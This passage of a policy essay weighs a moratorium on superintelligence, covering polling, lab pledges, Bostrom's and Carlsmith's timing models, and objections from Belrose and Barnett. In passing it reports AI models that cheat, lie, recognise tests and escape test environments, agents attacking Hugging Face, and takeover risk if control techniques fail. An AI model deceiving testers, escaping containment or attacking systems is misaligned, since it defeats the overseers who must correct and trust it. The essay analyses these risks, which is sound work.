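Scientists are far from agreement on the first condition in the 2025 statement. Aaron Scher of MIRI, citing a survey by AI Impacts, says the median AI researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 10 percent. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of a takeover are overblown and considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger. Christiano thinks a takeover would be roughly as likely as not if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He would probably slow development now, until governments and companies have the means to slow it more sharply.

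There is no consensus that superintelligence would be safe or that it would be catastrophic. A prohibition on the statement's terms would therefore stay in force, but if governments required a consensus that it would be catastrophic before acting, the prohibition would not begin.

Public opinion in the United States is more one-sided. In the Future of Life Institute's own polling, 64 percent agreed with its 2025 statement and 5 percent supported the status quo (Zvi, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). The institute organised the statement, so its poll deserves some suspicion, but later surveys had similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64 percent of American adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent think development is too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent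 were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*).

These figures show that many people favor restraint, but they don't measure how much people would give up for it. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still object to losing a tool they use at work. Opinion also varies by region. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. If "strong public buy-in" meant support in every major country, the most nervous country could keep the prohibition in place long after others wanted it to end.

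### Quick to agree, free to leave

Agreement came much faster than a sceptic would have predicted from the 2023 letter, which the labs ignored. Leaders of four rival AI companies endorsed the same idea within days. About nine weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic had both let in outside evaluators. Two hostile governments had agreed on an incident channel within a fortnight. In a stag hunt, even statements of support can help, because a company that believes its rivals want to slow down has less reason to rush. Making a false promise is also somewhat riskier for a company that has let evaluators in.

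However, almost none of this was binding. No company would pay a fine for leaving its evaluators without access, and no country would break a treaty by racing. The parties mostly agreed to things that required them to give up little, such as evaluators, a hotline and the principle of human control. They didn't agree to limit the rate of progress, which would mean giving up market share or military advantage. In February, when it thought its competitors were pulling ahead, Anthropic had already dropped one pledge to pause.

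The events of the autumn weakened one premise of the tech-first argument and strengthened another. A developer can less easily claim that it must hurry because its rivals would never consider slowing down, now that most of the leading American developers have said publicly that they want to slow down. But the claim that regulation won't arrive in time is more plausible, because the companies asked for government help and the president refused. In 2023 the obvious obstacle to a slowdown was that companies would not stop, whereas by December 2026 at least some of them were asking for limits that only governments could enforce, and the government with power over most of them did not want to enforce such limits.

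## Whether the time gained is worth the delay

Even if every country kept to a moratorium, people who died during it could miss years of life that a safe superintelligence might have given them by curing most diseases. The world would also have to face nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics without superintelligence. A halt is worthwhile only if AI becomes safer fast enough during it to outweigh these harms.

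### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a fatal disease. The patient may die during the operation, but refusing it isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will die within several decades if nothing changes.

The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist, which is unusual for Nick Bostrom. In 2003 he calculated that if all possible future people count, cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent collapse) by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

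Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, new medicine will keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them about 1,400 more years, and that if it goes badly, everyone will die at once. If people had to launch it now or never, launching would give them longer lives on average unless the chance of disaster was above 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, which is more than the 40 they already have.

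He then allows them to wait. Safety work reduces the chance of disaster by a fixed proportion each year, but people also die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year before the launch. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

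If the risk falls by 10 percent a year (an *r* of about 0.105), they should launch when it reaches about 19 percent. If it halves every year, they should wait until it falls to about 3.4 percent. Starting from a 20 percent risk, they would therefore wait eight months in the first case and 2.6 years in the second.

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cover starting risks from 1 to 99 percent, and few of the best delays exceed five years. The main exception is when the risk starts at 50 percent or more and falls by 10 percent a year, which gives delays of 9 to 16 years. The best delay is shorter when the risk falls faster, because the work is finished sooner, and usually also when it falls much more slowly, because waiting then reduces the risk very little.

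Much of the case for hurrying depends on a forecast of how far medicine would extend life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice would fall from 97 to 33 percent. In the timing formula, the wait would rise from eight months to about 11 years, given a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year.

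### Whose lives and whose choice

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people don't want what the calculation assumes they want. He thinks an average person would not accept a 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Carlsmith similarly argues that, on these assumptions, people should already be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, but that hardly anyone lives that way and it isn't clear that this is a mistake.

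Haggstrom also complains that the paper never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble. The surgery comparison is weakest here because, unlike a patient, whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everyone.

People would also disagree about when to launch. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch. He rejects the idea that 70 years of life is enough for anyone. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

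In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value one life. By that measure, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person. But deaths during a delay count at the same value, so this is a strong argument for spending far more money on safety, which causes no delay, and a weaker one for a halt.

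### Carlsmith's simpler test

Carlsmith asks only whether one more year of delay is worth it. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, or 60 million of 8 billion people. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent a year, or roughly 10 percent a century. He concludes that another year of delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, even if superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths and catastrophes.

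If the risk from AI is 20 percent, launching now gives people an 80 percent chance of a good outcome. An average person has a 99.25 percent chance of surviving a one-year delay, so waiting is better for them if the risk falls below about 19.4 percent, a drop of 0.6 points. Humanity has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving the year, so for someone who cares only about its survival, the required drop is less than 0.1 points.

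Carlsmith finds it easy to believe that safety work could achieve this for at least several years, though maybe not for decades. He also thinks Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year is too high. A population with 40 years left on average loses far fewer than one in 40 of its members in the first year, because most deaths come in old age. But a rate of 0.75 percent becomes too low during a long halt, as the people alive at the start grow older.

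The table applies the same method to the two death rates and to humanity's survival, with a starting risk from AI of 20 percent. The last column assumes that a successful superintelligence ends the other existential risks.

| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Best wait for living people, at 2.5% deaths a year | Best wait for living people, at 0.75% | Best wait for humanity's survival, at 0.1% other risk a year |
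|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 79 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 7.1 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |

Counting future people changes the answer by less than a year and a half if safety research goes very fast, but by decades if it goes slowly. All the answers are far below the 10 million years from the 2003 calculation because they include the risk of other catastrophes, which that calculation ignored. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a thousand years is 63 percent.

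Nobody knows which row describes the real world. Anthropic's audit scores improved during 2025, but those scores don't measure the chance of extinction. Researchers also disagree about how high that chance was to begin with, from Dalrymple's 5–8 percent to the near certainty of MIRI's leaders.

Other dangers may also change during the halt. Each year of waiting does more harm if existing AI helps more people make biological weapons, and less if it helps doctors slow aging. Carlsmith expects the early gains in safety to outweigh a rise in other risks, but he warns against demanding something like a formal proof before the halt ends. Once the risk from AI is low and falling slowly, another year of waiting may do more harm than good.

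Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the same two dangers for humanity as a whole. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. By the method used in the table, humanity should launch at a risk of about 3 percent if safety work cuts the risk by 3 percent a year. Binder adds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks. Better safety techniques might therefore lead them to launch sooner, and would not always make the world safer.

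### When to spend the time

A year of delay may be worth more at one stage than at another. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system that could become superintelligent but before they release it widely, since they could study the system itself and use it to help with the research. He therefore advises moving quickly to reach that stage and slowing down once there. In his main examples, the risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next twelve, and much more slowly after that. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best pause at that stage is never longer than 1.3 years.

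Many of the pauses he finds best last exactly 1.3 years, because he assumes the period of fast progress ends then. He has no data on how long such a period would last. If it lasted five years, a longer pause would often be best.

He also assumes that disaster can happen only at launch, although the July break-in showed that a system can do damage before its release. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers racing to the point where AI could take over safety research and pausing only then. This plan probably carries a substantial risk of AI takeover if the techniques for controlling AI stop working before that point. The roadmap still favors accepting some of that risk when time is short, because doing so leaves more of that time for work on a safe handover.

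A careful developer may not be able to make this choice alone. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates how much time for safety work different levels of political will might provide. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, the US government one to three, and a leading company acting alone two to nine months. In the table, even the fastest safety progress calls for more than nine months, so a company's lead would usually run out too soon. An international halt could last long enough, but Bostrom sees more ways for it to go wrong.

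### Would alignment research stall?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Her first reason was that engineers make systems safe by testing them and fixing what goes wrong, and a pause would have left them nothing stronger than GPT-4 to test. She pointed out that before 2020 alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, and they spent years on theories that turned out to be of little use.

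The objection that researchers would have too little to study during a halt was strong in 2023, when Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned. It is weaker now that researchers have models that cheat, lie, recognise tests and escape from test environments. During a halt, they would have plenty of these real failures to study, and they could use the same models to do much of the research.

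The objection still applies to a very long or very strict halt. Researchers would eventually learn most of what they can from today's models, and the next generation might fail in new ways. MIRI's draft treaty would also limit how much anyone could retrain a large model, which could rule out some useful alignment experiments. A halt designed to give researchers time should allow those experiments under supervision.

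### Progress stored up during a halt

Belrose's second worry was a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the halt ends. If governments stop large training runs but chipmakers keep improving chips, developers will be able to use several years of improvements at once. In her example, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. This stored-up potential, called an overhang, is dangerous because developers would skip the intermediate models on which they might have caught their mistakes.

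Governments could reduce the overhang by including chips in the halt, as MIRI's draft and the hardwired pause do. They could also raise the limits in steps. Doubling the permitted compute once a year would spread a 16-fold increase over four years. Belrose doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule, especially if a country outside the agreement were catching up. That is a good reason to write the schedule into the treaty at the start, though a government in a hurry could still break it.

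The models of 2026 have made one part of this objection stronger. They can do more by reasoning for longer, so cheaper chips would make a model more capable even if its training had stopped. A halt that exempted chips would therefore allow larger gains in capability than it would have in 2023.

Belrose assumed that without a pause, AI would probably improve gradually, and each generation would help people align the next. This part of the argument has also become weaker, because AI is already speeding up AI research. If AI soon does most of that research, its abilities could jump suddenly even without a pause, and stopping automated research might be the way to prevent that.

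### Work that moves elsewhere

Belrose also expected a pause to move development to places with laxer rules. Companies could train models on rented chips abroad, the least cautious researchers would leave first, and other governments would invest heavily while they had a chance to overtake. People who ignored the pause would then build the most dangerous systems.

This is her best argument against a halt in the United States alone. It is less persuasive against an agreement that includes China and controls the chip supply, because few places outside the agreement could assemble enough chips for a frontier training run. However, since 2023 developers have found cheap ways to improve existing models, so small groups could do more with models that are already public.

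A national security exemption would create a similar problem inside the agreement. Bostrom warns that it would push AI work from civilian companies into the military, where there is less outside scrutiny and more interest in weapons. Lighter inspections at military sites would make this shift more attractive.

### A halt that never ends

Barnett's main fear in 2023 was that a temporary halt would become permanent. He cited Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident and later abandoned it entirely. Legislators could also make a ban indefinite from the start, or regulators could keep adding requirements until nobody could meet them.

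He thought a halt on AI would probably be extended by default. Nobody knows how to prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions, so a halt that required such proof might last for decades or even centuries. The overhang would grow each year, making it look more dangerous to end the halt. People who wanted to protect their jobs would support keeping the halt, whatever the safety research showed.

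Bostrom describes another way this could happen. Officials could keep postponing a risky launch, much as a swimmer who means to get into cold water may keep waiting another minute. Even if no individual changed their mind, each new group of officials could reasonably prefer to wait, because the people in charge would usually be neither very old nor very ill.

The best protection against a permanent halt is an expiry date, as in Finke's plan. Governments could still renew the halt, but its supporters would have to win the argument each time. Falling training costs also make a permanent halt hard to maintain, which is one reason Carlsmith doubts that the world could choose never to build superintelligence. He also thinks that choice would be a serious mistake.

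Barnett answered the point about difficulty by arguing that if an indefinite halt needed a worldwide police state to survive, it would either fail or do terrible damage, and both outcomes count against attempting it. But governments can choose a halt of a few years without committing to the next fifty, and they would have a chance to end it before the surveillance became intolerable.

Since 2023, Anthropic's inconclusive tests for biological risk have given some support to Barnett's fear that a standard of proof might keep a halt going indefinitely. His doubts about the danger now look less well supported. He thought AI systems would probably turn out more ethical than most people, partly because GPT-4 understood human morality so well. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved no better than GPT-4, despite being far more capable.

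### Who would control the halt

A body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could abuse its power. Carlsmith is not very worried about this when the regulator covers only one country. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe planes without building any, and the Food and Drug Administration can refuse a drug without becoming the only company that makes drugs. A national AI regulator could likewise block a model without owning it.

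The separation is harder to maintain between countries, because rivals may not trust any outsider with their secrets. The countries might merge their work into one international project, or the strongest might impose restraint on the others by force. Either way, the body that decided who could build superintelligence might also be the one that had it. The danger increases if inspectors have to look for forbidden research as well as chips. Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody is doing such research "extremely scary".

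But racing concentrates power too. A company or government that got superintelligence first could become far more powerful than any treaty inspector, and would have had less time to accept limits on what it could do. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing their decisions and setting an end date for their powers. Giving the enforcing body authority to stop projects but no laboratory of its own would also help.

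A longer halt would make the enforcing body more dangerous, because a halt of several decades would need much more intrusive checks than one of a few years. The later years would probably also add less safety than the early ones. Short halts therefore offer more safety per year with less risk from enforcement, unless alignment is as hard as MIRI believes.

### Ground lost to authoritarian states

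A joint halt could freeze every country in its present position, but in practice the leader might lose more than its rivals. The rivals could use the time to build their own chip industries, and they could learn the leader's methods by reviewing its safety cases. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this, and he isn't willing to ignore the danger of an authoritarian state using AI to become permanently dominant.

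Some advocates of a halt reply that it makes no difference who builds a superintelligence, because nobody will control it. That is convincing only to someone who is almost sure alignment will fail. Everyone else has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of permanent authoritarian rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt cuts the first risk by 10 percentage points but raises the second by 20. The halt is then worth it only if permanent authoritarian rule is less than half as bad as extinction. If better terms for the halt reduced the 20 points to 5, it would be worth it even for someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad.

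The terms of a halt matter more now than they did in 2023, because Chinese developers are close behind. The United States has such a short lead that it would lose little from a joint halt that also stops China.
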